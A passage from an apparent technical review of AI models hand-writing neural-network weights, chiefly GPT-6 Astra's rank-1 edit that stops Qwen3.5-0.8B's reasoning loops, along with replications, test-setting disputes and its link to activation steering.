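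Maier notes that the opponents sampled their moves from the probabilities they had calculated and did not look ahead. Astra's win rates against these networks therefore don't indicate how it would do against a competent player. Nobody has compared the Go results with ordinary code either, as the Turing team did for the MinAtar games. The comparison would be more informative for Go, because a program could follow a group of stones as far as necessary, whereas the network has only six hidden layers in which to do so.

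### Digits and the need for data

Unlike games, most tasks that people use neural networks for have no rules that Astra can read. Recognizing handwritten digits is a simple example. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier in one reply, without tools or images. Its three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test digits right. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0% right, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%.

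Astra described the digits much as a person might, with detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops. It recognised between 74% and 86% of 0s and 1s this way, but at most 23% of 9s. People know what a 9 looks like, but they can't say how often its loop is left open or how far its tail leans. Gradient descent gets this information from the images. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, where nearly all of Astra's benchmark failures involved learned weights and real data it had not seen.

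Claude Fable 5.2 did much better in Toumbourou's experiment, where it could revise its digit classifier 50 times. The classifier was a convolutional network with 5,994 weights. Its filters slide over the whole image, so Claude had to write each line detector only once. In the best run, the first network scored 71%, and the hand-designed detectors reached 83% by attempt 18. At attempt 31, Claude rebuilt the classifier from measurements and scored 89%. The final score was 91.3%.

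Claude made its measurements with the table of confused digits that it received after each attempt. If a network answers "1" whenever a loop detector fires and "0" otherwise, the table counts how often each digit sets off the detector. All three runs then used log-odds, a standard way to turn counts into weights. If the detector fired on 90% of 0s and 5% of 7s, for example, a loop should add

ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

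to the score for 0 compared with the score for 7.

This is a simple form of statistical learning, even though the rules banned fitting inside the code. The three runs were still improving when the attempts ran out, and more feedback might have helped. But the difference between Astra's 50% and Claude's 90% can't be attributed to feedback alone, since the model, the type of network and the tools also differed.

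### Tables instead of transformers

Designers chose the transformer partly because gradient descent works well on it, a reason that doesn't apply to a model writing weights by hand. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ten example questions from a school science test, each with four options, and asked them to write a network that could answer the rest. In some runs the models filled in an existing design, and in others they could invent their own.

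| How the network got its weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Gradient descent from random weights, two-layer transformer | 29.8% |
| Claude, writing into a two-layer transformer | 36.1% |
| Claude, own design, first version | 50.8% |
| Claude, own design, fifth version | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, already pretrained, then fine-tuned | 82.1% |

All three models invented the same thing, a table of facts. Claude wrote 4,288 short sentences and turned each into a row that marks the concepts in it. To answer a question, the program compares every row i with the question and with each option c:

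score of c = the largest value of (kᵢ · q)(kᵢ · o_c)

Here kᵢ marks the concepts in the row, q those in the question, and o_c those that the option adds. The product is large only if one fact matches both the question and the option's added concepts. For a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the program finds the sentence "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". This sentence gives the option "hollow bones" a support of 70, while the best facts for the other options give at most 22.

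A writer who can't use gradients needs to know which number caused a mistake, and the table makes that possible. Removing one sentence from Claude's first version changed an average of 0.9 out of 3,530 answers. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the facts interfered with each other, and the transformer did worse than an ordinary keyword search over the sentences.

The lead over gradient descent is less impressive than it looks, because the transformer that scored 29.8% had learned only from 3,358 questions, while Claude contributed thousands of facts from its own training. Qwen, which was also trained on a great deal of text, scored far higher than every written network. The fact table is also close to a search engine with weighted keywords. It is a reasonable design for a network built without gradients, but it lacks the dense layers that most people mean by a neural network.

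Kim's language model combines the two approaches in a trained transformer that reads from tables of counts. A program filled those tables, which make up 97% of the stored bytes, so no language model chose their numbers one at a time. Some tables predict the next token from the last one to five tokens, and others use earlier tokens with gaps between them, groups of synonyms or associations between concepts. The transformer receives these predictions after its fourth layer and again at its output, and learns how much weight to give each source.

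Kim estimates that the tables improved the model's predictions about as much as making the network one and a half times larger would. They also raised its average score on ten standard tests by 1.2 points. Predictions kept improving each time Kim doubled the number of entries in use, so larger tables might help more. The work shows that a language model can write a useful program for making weights, a more promising route to large networks than writing each weight by hand.

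Kim's separate store for new facts works more like Ok and Lee's table. With 10,000 facts added, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the questions about them and 97.4% of the rephrased ones. Fine-tuning the model on the same facts recovered at most 36.3% and ruined its general predictions. The store avoids that damage by supplying an answer only when the subject's name appears word for word in the last 64 tokens, so it can't help with questions that describe the subject without naming it.

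## How Astra edited Qwen, step by step

In the Qwen experiment, Astra kept almost all of the weights that Alibaba had trained and looked for a small change that would make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Nobody knows how to write a whole language model by hand, the way Astra wrote its Breakout player. Barry reconstructed Astra's most successful attempt from the MIT group's logs.

### What Astra had to work with

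In this attempt, Astra could inspect Qwen's weights in Python and run up to 50 forward passes, but it had no access to gradients. It could use each pass either to have Qwen answer a batch of the GSM8K and MATH practice problems or to run Qwen on Astra's own texts and record the vectors inside the model.

The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Astra began by inspecting Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was a critical problem. In a typical loop, Qwen writes something like "wait, let me verify", repeats a check it has already made, and then keeps writing the same words until it runs out of tokens.

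Qwen looped even though the test settings discouraged repetition. The settings listed in *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) include a presence penalty, which makes any token that has already appeared in the answer less likely to appear again.

### A direction for looping

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair consisted of a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer, which gave it a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts (m_L) and those from the productive texts (m_P), subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

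u = (m_L − m_P) / ‖m_L − m_P‖

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the averages were (0.9, 0.4) for looping and (0.3, 0.4) for productive text. The difference is (0.6, 0), so u is (1, 0). The second entry of u is 0 because both averages have the same second entry.

The pairs are useful for the same reason. Both texts in a pair deal with the same problem, so whatever Qwen's vectors encode about that problem should mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the repetition. With only eight texts, other differences, such as length or wording, could also remain, so Astra still had to test whether u was related to Qwen's failures. Astra had found u in about 15 minutes.

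### Changing what a column writes

In each layer, the MLP ends by turning 3,584 activations into the 1,024 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. It uses a matrix with one column of 1,024 weights for each activation:

MLP output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The columns w stay the same while the model runs. The activations h change with every token and determine how much of each column the layer adds.

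To measure how far a column points along u, Astra could take the dot product u·w, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A column with a large positive value pushes Qwen towards looping whenever its activation is positive. Astra replaced each column it chose with

w − α(u·w)u

where α sets the strength of the edit. Take u = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.2), so that u·w = 0.5. With α = 1, the new column is (0, 0.2), which adds nothing along u. With α = 6, the formula subtracts 3 from the first entry instead of 0.5, and the new column is (−2.5, 0.2). It now pushes five times as hard as before, in the opposite direction. The second entry stays at 0.2 either way, because the edit only affects the part of a column that lies along u.

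The amount the column adds to the residual stream still depends on the activation, h. If h is 2 at some token, the original column adds (1.0, 0.4) and the edited one adds (−5.0, 0.4). If h is zero, neither adds anything.

Astra's final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers

64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights

That is about 0.016% of 800 million. Syed counts 873 million weights in the whole model and gets 0.015%.

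Under the user name RikiyaT, Takehi offers the edited model for download in *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders can check this description against the file. Syed did so and found that only the two expected matrices differed from the original, and that the changes fitted the formula with α = 6 almost exactly. In total, 130,188 numbers had changed. The edit should have changed another 884, but those changes were too small to survive rounding in the 16-bit format Qwen uses to store its weights.

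Syed also found that the cosine between the directions in the two layers is 0.85, ignoring sign, where 1 would mean the same direction. Astra therefore seems to have used a slightly different u for each layer.

### Eight hours of trial and error

The formula doesn't specify which columns to change or how strongly to change them. Astra tested several combinations, each on a fresh batch of practice problems. The accuracies are from Barry.

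| Change to layers 15 and 19 | Effect on an edited column's push along u | Practice problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 9% |
| Random direction instead of u | Little or none | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | Removed | 33% |
| Every column, α = 2 | Reversed, same size | 43% |
| Every column, α = 3 | Reversed, twice the size | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | Reversed, five times the size | 55% |

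The random direction was an important control because it tested whether any disturbance in the middle of the network would get Qwen out of its loops. It left accuracy close to where it started, which suggests that the effect was specific to u.

Removing the push altogether raised accuracy to 33%. Reversing it helped more, probably because layers 15 and 19 are not the only ones that write along u. At α = 1, these two layers stop contributing to the loop, but the attention parts and the other 22 MLPs still can. At higher strengths, the two edited layers also cancel some of what the rest of the model adds.

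For the final version, Astra limited the edit to the 64 columns in each layer, fewer than one in 50, that wrote the most along u on looping text. A column that is active mainly during loops can take a much stronger edit without disturbing Qwen's ordinary reasoning.

The rise from 48% to 55% may not be a real improvement. If a batch held 200 problems, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the last few rows of the table could be in the wrong order. The jump from 9% to 33% is far too large to be sampling error.

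Astra used 28 forward passes and about eight hours on these choices. It spent the last 17 passes retesting the finished edit, which would leave five for the diagnosis and for finding u. Franzen gives 20.3 hours for the whole attempt, which would have been 15.6 without the service outage. The edit was final after about ten hours, so Astra could have saved much of the time by stopping earlier.

### What the edit does during a loop

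An edit to fixed weights is always active, so Astra's edit could easily have interfered with good reasoning too. Two outside measurements suggest it acts mainly where Astra intended.

TabbyML recorded Qwen getting stuck in four loops and calculated the push that the edit would add at each token. The push was about two to four times as large inside the loops as in the rest of the same runs. Syed found that the 64 columns wrote 40–56% more along u in looping answers than in finished ones. Syed's difference is smaller, perhaps because a looping answer also contains the ordinary reasoning that came before the loop. On either measure, the edit is also active during productive reasoning.

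Syed then measured the cosine between the residual stream and u on looping text. The edit lowered it from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19. Overall, the edit brings the residual stream close to neutral along u, even though it multiplies each column's push by −5. The 128 edited columns seem to offset most of what the rest of Qwen writes along u.

TabbyML also ran both versions of Qwen over the same looping text. Inside a loop, the original model gave its next token a probability below 90% only 0.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the edited model. In a loop 100 tokens long, that is about 16 places per round for the edited model and fewer than one for the original. Qwen picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each of these places is a chance to write something else and escape the loop. TabbyML warns that four loops and one comparison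 run show only a correlation.

### The scores

The MIT group tested both versions of Qwen with the same sampling settings on problems that Astra had not seen. Barry later repeated the three benchmark tests.

| Test | Original, MIT | Edited, MIT | Original, Barry | Edited, Barry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% | 7.0% | 50.9% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% | 14.1% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
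| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% | Not given | Not given |

The result is solid, at least for this edit under these settings, since none of the repeats scored below the published figure. Syed's own run of the edited model scored 55.7% on MATH-500, and he lists another re-run at 51.0%. Random sampling should move these averages by only a point or two, so the gap between 48.1% and 55.7% probably has another cause, such as a difference in software or grading.

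The edited model did about as well on new problems as on the practice problems Astra used during its search. It got 55% of the practice problems right, and its two final mathematics scores average 57.6%, so Astra's change did not work only on the practice problems.

Astra had no practice problems from IFEval, but the threefold gain there is easy to explain because Qwen also gets stuck in loops when it thinks about instructions. The gain is good evidence that Astra repaired a general fault, but only weak evidence that the edited model understands instructions better.

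### Credit for unfinished answers

The MIT group must have given the original model credit for some answers that never finished. The model hit the token limit on 93.0% of its answers, so only 7.0% finished, yet 7.9% were counted as correct. Syed reports that the group sampled four answers to each of the 500 problems, or 2,000 in total. About 140 of these finished and about 158 were counted as correct, so at least 18 of the correct ones were unfinished.

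This can happen because models usually put their final answer in a box, and Qwen may box an answer partway through its reasoning and then keep checking. Syed lists the MIT scores as "any correct", meaning the last boxed answer counts whether or not the model stopped. This is his interpretation of MIT's method, but the arithmetic supports it. Barry is therefore slightly wrong to say the 93% ran into the limit "without ever reaching an answer".

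Giving credit for unfinished answers makes little difference to the size of the gain. In Syed's run, the edited model scored 55.7% with that credit and 52.1% without it. If the same 3.6 points were subtracted from the MIT group's figure, the edited model would score about 44.5%, and the original could score no more than 7.0%.

The unfinished answers suggest that Qwen could already solve some of the problems before the edit. Syed found that the original model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and no presence penalty, closed its thinking in only one or two of 500 answers, but 15.4% of the answers were correct. Qwen had often written down the right result and then failed to stop. With thinking mode off, when it rarely gets stuck in a loop, it scored 41.0%.

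This supports the MIT group's explanation that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". The share of finished answers rose by 59.9 points, and accuracy rose by 40.2 points. When the edited model closed its thinking in Syed's run, its answer was correct 76.8% of the time. A third of its answers still failed to finish, and these probably include many of the harder problems.

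### One attempt at each budget

The MIT group ran Astra only once at each budget. Qwen scored just 14.1% on MATH-500 after the edit Astra made with 25 forward passes. Maier concludes that nobody knows how much a second run would have differed.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) later set up a similar task at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They gave Astra the same target, 50 forward passes, the same sampling settings and much the same practice problems, plus some harder competition questions. They ran the search three times.

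| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

All three searches ended in Qwen's last layer, whereas the MIT edit is in layers 15 and 19. A change in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. In the first search, Astra changed a single column. It compared the vectors Qwen uses for words of doubt, such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", with those for words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next", instead of writing pairs of texts. It then subtracted the difference from the column. Whenever the activation for that column is positive, the edit makes Qwen less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to write "Therefore".

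The prompts differed, which makes the searches harder to compare. In the two more successful searches, Hu and colleagues asked for a broad improvement from the start. In the search that gained only 5.00 points, they told Astra to concentrate on loops and broadened the task after 46 of its 50 passes. One run isn't enough to conclude that the prompt caused the smaller gain, but telling Astra which fault to fix clearly doesn't guarantee a good repair.

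The three Shanghai searches had the same budget but gained between 5 and 29 points, so the poor result at 25 passes in the MIT experiment may have been bad luck. Astra's 40.2-point gain at 50 passes, larger than any in the Shanghai searches, may equally have been good luck. A larger budget presumably helps because Astra can test more ideas, but the MIT scores can't show how much.

### A model that rarely loops

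Astra had the same budget of up to 50 forward passes for Google's Gemma 3 270M, the group's control model, and raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Honnibal lists the attempt as a failure. The 0.9-point difference is four or five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

Qwen and Gemma started from almost the same low score for different reasons, so the score alone was a poor guide to whether Astra could raise it. Qwen scored 7.9% mostly because it didn't finish its answers, which Astra could fix. Gemma finished its answers but got them wrong. To raise Gemma's score, Astra would have had to make it better at mathematics, and it found no edit that did.

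Gemma is only one model, however, and has about a third as many weights as Qwen, so it may be too small to do competition mathematics however its weights are edited. A stronger control would use a model that finishes its answers and gets perhaps half of them right, giving Astra some ability to work with and plenty of room to improve it.

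## How much of the maths gain depends on the test settings?

In the MIT group's test, Astra raised Qwen's mathematics score from 7.9% to 48.1%, which Franzen correctly described in the first press report as a "roughly sixfold" increase. But Alibaba ships the model with its thinking mode off, and in that mode the unedited model scores about 45%, only about three points below the edited model's 48.1%.

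### Thinking, temperature and the token limit

With thinking off, Qwen skips the separate reasoning passage and starts on the answer, though it can still work through the problem in the answer itself. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) found in *Steering Out of the Loop* that the unedited model used an average of 8,300 tokens per MATH-500 problem in this setting.

Temperature controls how much chance there is in the choice of the next token. The model gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the probability of token i is

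pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A lower temperature makes a model more likely to pick the token with the highest score. Suppose a model is in a loop, and the next token of the loop scores 2 points more than the only alternative. The model has a 3.4% chance of picking the alternative at a temperature of 0.6, and an 11.9% chance at 1.0.

A second setting, top-p, makes the difference larger. At a top-p of 0.95, the model samples only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a combined 95%. In the example, the loop's next word has a probability of 96.6% at T = 0.6, so the alternative is excluded and the loop is certain to continue. At T = 1.0, the model leaves the loop at this point about one time in eight.

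Raising the token limit helps a model that is slow, but not one that is stuck.

Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the model and gave it its name, lists recommended settings for text on the model's download page.

| | MIT test | Recommended, thinking on | Recommended, thinking off (the default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Presence penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
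| Token limit | 32,768 | 32,768 for most questions, 81,920 for competition maths | The same |

The team recommends a temperature of 0.6 for images and precise coding. The MIT group's combination isn't arbitrary, though, because the team used the same temperature, top-p and presence penalty for its own image benchmarks with thinking on, and some of those tests are mathematical. It used a temperature of 1.0 for its text benchmarks.

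The team also warns that this model is "more prone to entering thinking loops" than other Qwen3.5 models, and advises developers to adjust the settings and interrupt any loops. The warning applies to the recommended settings, so the MIT group's choice of a temperature of 0.6 did not cause the looping, although the lower temperature makes it worse.

### The unedited model with thinking off

On 3 November, the day after the MIT post, a user opened issue 4 on the GitHub page where the authors had released their logs. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) names the user as Carlos Toledo. According to Novaknown, Toledo first repeated the MIT baseline and got 7.2%, with 93.1% of the answers reaching the limit of 32,768 tokens. Toledo then kept the same limit but switched to the settings recommended for use with thinking turned off. The unedited model scored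 between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers were counted.

Under the MIT settings, about 1,860 of Toledo's 2,000 answers hit the length limit before finishing. With thinking off, only six (0.3%) did, so credit for unfinished answers can't explain a 7.7-point spread. Something else in the grading must explain it, perhaps which forms of a final answer it accepts. Toledo told the authors that the unedited model "lands where the edited one lands under yours".

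With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score fell to 30.0%, and Toledo agreed that it "depends on the token limit as much as on the model". Yang and colleagues got 43.3% with nearly the same limit. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which apparently gives shorter answers but also more that never end. With thinking off, about 14% of their answers were still unfinished at 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.3% of Toledo's.

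Radar Digital cautions that Toledo's result can't be compared directly with the edited model's because the two tests used different settings. A fair comparison requires testing the edited model with thinking off as well.

### Edited or not, thinking on or off

Jonathan Coletti ran all four combinations on MATH-500 in an independent replication, and Novaknown reports the scores.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
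|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit raises the maths score by 42.8 points with thinking on but lowers it by 2.2 points with thinking off. The 95% interval for that loss runs from −4.3 to −0.1, so the true loss could be close to zero. With thinking off, the edited model also scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval. Together, the three results suggest that the edit slightly reduces performance when thinking is off.

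Turning thinking off and editing the weights each remove most of the loops, and doing both brings no further gain. If the edit had made Qwen better at mathematics in general, it should also have brought some improvement with thinking off.

Novaknown concludes that people who downloaded the edit "got a slightly worse model". This is true only for people who leave thinking off, and perhaps not for all of them. Yang and colleagues also ran both versions with thinking off, on the problems where the unedited model had looped every time under the MIT settings. They used MATH-500, GSM8K and the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with about ten options per question.

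| Always-looping problems, thinking off | Unedited answers cut off at the limit | Edited answers cut off | Change in score from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17% | 0% | +3.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 16% | 0% | +3.7 points |
| GSM8K | 2% | 0% | −2.0 points |

With thinking off, the edit seems to help where some loops remain and hurt slightly where there are hardly any. Coletti's losses would fit this pattern if the thinking-off runs, like Toledo's, rarely looped.

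### Higher temperature and longer answers

Yang and colleagues tested eight ways to reduce looping without changing any weights, a comparison that Maier had found missing from the MIT post. The table shows three of them.

| Setting | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MATH-500 answers that finished | Average tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, MIT settings | 7.6% | 13.7% | 7.1% | 30,900 |
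| Unedited, temperature 1.0 | 17.6% | 33.2% | 18.0% | 29,600 |
| Unedited, thinking closed when a detector finds a loop | 33.6% | 53.0% | 34.1% | 10,900 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 85.9% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit, MIT settings | 51.7% | 67.6% | 69.1% | 21,900 |

Thinking off recovers 41.0 of the 44.1 points that the edit gained on MATH-500, or 93%. On GSM8K it recovers 82%.

At the recommended thinking temperature of 1.0, the baseline score more than doubles to 17.6%, though four in five answers still run to the limit. Kundu's Claude-made edit works partly by raising the effective temperature, and that part alone gave a similar score of 20.9–22.1%. With a baseline of 17.6%, the "sixfold" gain would be roughly threefold if the edited model's score stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published a test of Astra's edit at 1.0, so its gain there remains unknown. The edited model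 would have to lose about two-thirds of its score to fall back to the baseline, which seems unlikely.

The longer limit made almost no difference to the unedited model. Yang and colleagues allowed it 81,920 tokens for one sample of each MATH-500 problem, still at a temperature of 0.6. Of the 454 answers that were incomplete at 32,768 tokens, only one finished, and the score rose from 9.4% to 9.6%. The edited model finished 69 of its 145 incomplete answers and got 25 of them right, which raised its score to 56.2%. The MIT group's shorter limit therefore slightly understated the benefit of the edit.

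The result on instruction following may depend more on temperature. The Qwen team reports an IFEval score of 44.0% with thinking on at temperature 1.0, and 52.1% with thinking off. The MIT group measured 21.0% for the same unedited model. Differences in scoring could explain part of that gap, but Kundu found that the temperature change accounted for nearly all the IFEval gain from the Claude edit. Astra's edited model scored 62.3%, higher than either of the Qwen team's figures, so the edit may still have helped, but the 41-point gain over the MIT baseline probably overstates its effect.

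### The authors' reply

The authors answered these objections in their post's FAQ, which Novaknown quotes. They wrote that they had tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops" and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights".

The MIT group had good reason to use a network with a fault, because they wanted to know whether a language model could find one and repair it. Their instructions, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, ruled out the easy fixes. Astra was not allowed to make Qwen's choices more or less random overall. It was also not allowed to make Qwen skip its thinking or end it early regardless of the problem, so an edit that imitated thinking-off mode would have broken the rules.

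Thinking mode is also worth repairing, because a developer who turns it off to escape the loops gives up some accuracy on the answers the model finishes. The Qwen team reports 42.3% on the full MMLU-Pro exam with thinking on and 29.7% with it off. Yang and colleagues compared MATH-500 answers that both settings finished, and found that the edited model with thinking on got 77.5% right, while the unedited model with thinking off got 65.2%.

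However, the reply doesn't justify leading with a baseline of 7.9%. Novaknown complains that the MIT group turned on a mode that comes with a warning from the model's makers, then used it as the baseline for the repair. That is too harsh on the experiment, but it is a fair criticism of the headline, because a reader who sees only 7.9% and 48.1% can't tell that changing one setting would have produced most of the gain.

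### Did Qwen get better at mathematics?

The edit worked as intended, and at least three outside groups have reproduced the rise under the MIT group's settings. This doesn't establish that Qwen can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. The MIT group's other attempts suggest it may not, because the score rose sharply only when the loops stopped. After Astra's edits with 10 and 25 forward passes, 87.2% and 86.4% of answers still hit the limit, according to Novaknown, and the scores were only 12.3% and 14.1%.

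Yang and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts, and gave that model 32 more attempts at each, four with each of their eight remedies. It solved 325 of the problems at least once and never solved the other 101. Of the edited model's 747 correct answers, 97.7% were to problems the unedited model had solved. On GSM8K the figure was 99.3%. If the edit had added mathematical ability, many of the 747 correct answers should have been to the 101 problems the unedited model never solved.

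This comparison slightly favours the unedited model, because it had 32 attempts and the edited model had only four. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each version 32 attempts at the problems that remained unsolved. To check whether the method could detect newly taught ability, they also tested copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B that they had trained on correct solutions by a much larger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | MATH-500, of 101 unsolved | GSM8K, of 101 unsolved |
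|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit, thinking on | 36 | 41 |
| Unedited model, thinking off | 55 | 59 |
| Three copies trained on the larger model's solutions | 44–52 | 72–73 |

The unedited model solved more of the hard problems than the edited one on both tests. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence against a real improvement, because the trained copies beat the unedited model on that test, so the method would have detected a gain as large as theirs. On MATH-500, even the trained copies did not beat the unedited model, so the method could have missed a real improvement.

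The strongest evidence for the edit comes from MMLU-Pro, where it raised Qwen's score on the mathematics questions from 40.7% to 62.4%. Turning thinking off instead raised the score only to 52.9%, or 56% of the gain. But the questions are multiple choice, and the edited model finishes many more answers in thinking mode, so it has more chances to guess correctly. After correcting for chance, Yang and colleagues found no clear sign of new ability, which supports the paper's explanation that the edited model finishes answers Qwen could already work out. They could not rule out a small improvement that would let the model solve up to eight more of the 185 hardest questions.

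### What a user would gain

Users who leave Qwen on its default setting have little reason to install the edit. In Coletti's test, they would lose about two points.

They would get higher scores if they installed the edit and also turned thinking on, with a gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500 according to Coletti's results. Yang and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong and compared the edited model with the best of their eight remedies. The edited model led by 3.1 points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on MMLU-Pro maths. The MATH-500 lead is the least certain of the three because it is smaller than the 3.6-point difference between their run of the edited model and the MIT group's.

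The extra accuracy also requires more tokens. With thinking on, the edited model uses 2.6 times as many tokens as the unedited model with thinking off on MATH-500, and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. A user could instead generate several shorter answers with thinking off and take the most common result. On MATH-500, doing this with four answers, each limited to 8,192 tokens, scored 56.1% and used 15,100 tokens per problem, while one answer from the edited model scored 51.7% and used 21,900. On GSM8K, voting and the edit were about equal.

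On MMLU-Pro maths, voting among four short answers reached 56.9%, still 5.5 points below the edited model. The edit is also useful to anyone who needs a single answer with visible reasoning, or who has to use thinking mode for another purpose. For those users, the relevant baseline is the unedited model's score in thinking mode at a temperature of 1.0, which is 17.6% on MATH-500, rather than the thinking-off score.

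## Is the edit a known technique, and is a language model needed to find it?

Two weeks after the MIT post, Wang and colleagues argued that Astra had repaired Qwen with activation steering, a technique interpretability researchers already used, and had not invented a "native" way of editing weights. A few lines of algebra are enough to check this claim, but not Goedecke's claim that a good engineer would have done much the same. Other researchers have tried to reproduce Astra's repair without a language model.

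### Activation steering

In activation steering, a researcher changes a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. At a chosen layer, the software replaces each token's vector x with

x + c · u

where u is a direction that goes with some behaviour and c sets the strength. The weights stay the same. Researchers usually find u as Astra did, by subtracting the average vectors of two contrasting sets of texts. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, trace the technique to papers from 2023 and 2024.

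Directional ablation, a related method from 2024, removes a direction from a model's weights altogether. Astra did much the same in layers 15 and 19 when it edited every column at α = 1.

Hennara and colleagues report two known weaknesses of steering. A direction can capture accidental features of the texts used to build it, and prompting or fine-tuning often works better. Claude Opus 5.5 ran into the first problem in their experiments when it tried to make Qwen answer visual mathematics questions more concisely. It built a direction from long replies and short rewrites of them, but the edit also made Qwen skip its reasoning, and the practice score fell from 26.6% to 14.1%. The score rose only after Claude corrected the example texts and limited when the edit acts.

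### Why Astra's edit is a form of steering

Astra changed each column it edited by some multiple of u. The whole change to one layer's output matrix W is therefore uvᵀ, a matrix whose column j is u multiplied by the number vⱼ. For the columns Astra left alone, vⱼ is zero. A change of this form is called a rank-1 change.

The layer multiplies this matrix by the MLP's internal activations, h:

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

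The first term is what the layer added to the residual stream before the edit. The second is a push along u, as in ordinary steering, but its strength is v · h instead of a constant. Suppose h contains only two activations, and v = (−2, 0). The edit adds −4u if h is (2, 1) inside a loop, and nothing if h is (0, 1) during productive reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this "context-dependent activation steering" because the push depends on what the model is processing.

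Any change ΔW to this matrix adds ΔW · h to the layer's output, so every such edit can be described as adding some vector, and the algebra proves little by itself. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had already derived an approximate equivalence between steering and weight updates, along with the conditions under which steering can imitate fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues have a stronger case because Astra's edit to each layer adds only one direction, which Astra obtained by the standard method.

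Researchers had also built steering into a model's weights before. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a steering vector into rank-1 changes to selected neurons and attention heads without training. Its premise is that a small subset of components often governs a behaviour, so steering the whole model does needless harm. Astra applied the same idea when it narrowed its edit to 64 columns per layer. Like Astra's edit, *Steer2Edit* is more convenient than ordinary steering because any standard software can run the edited model.

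Astra seems to favour this form, since all three of the mathematics edits that Hu and colleagues obtained from it are rank-1 changes too.

Astra found u from Qwen's activations and used the weights only to measure how far each column points along u, so it never had to work out what any column was for. Takehi and colleagues therefore describe the process poorly when they write that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights". The edit is still "native" in their sense, but it isn't evidence that Astra understood Qwen's weights.

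Seeing the edit as steering also suggested how to improve it. In Astra's formula, vⱼ is −α(u · wⱼ), where wⱼ is the original column. A column gets a large change if it writes strongly along u, even if its activation is a poor sign of whether Qwen is looping. Choosing the columns that wrote most along u on looping text only partly corrects for this. Wang and colleagues kept the direction but trained a "sensing vector" that sets how strongly to push at each token. They report that this made the edit even more effective. The MIT group's rules would not have allowed Astra to train such a vector.

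### Choosing the columns with a linear program

Barry noticed that the slowest part of Astra's work, the eight hours spent choosing v, could be stated as a standard optimisation problem. Barry took Qwen's own answers and labelled tokens deep inside a loop as looping and tokens well before any loop as productive. The task is then to find numbers v that meet two conditions:

- v · h ≤ −δ for every looping token, so that the edit pushes at least δ away from looping
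- |v · h| ≤ ε for every productive token, so that it hardly disturbs good reasoning

Of all the v that meet the conditions, Barry wanted the one with the smallest sum |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₃₅₈₄|. The conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that engineers have solved routinely for decades. In practice no v satisfied every condition, so Barry's version allows violations but penalizes them.

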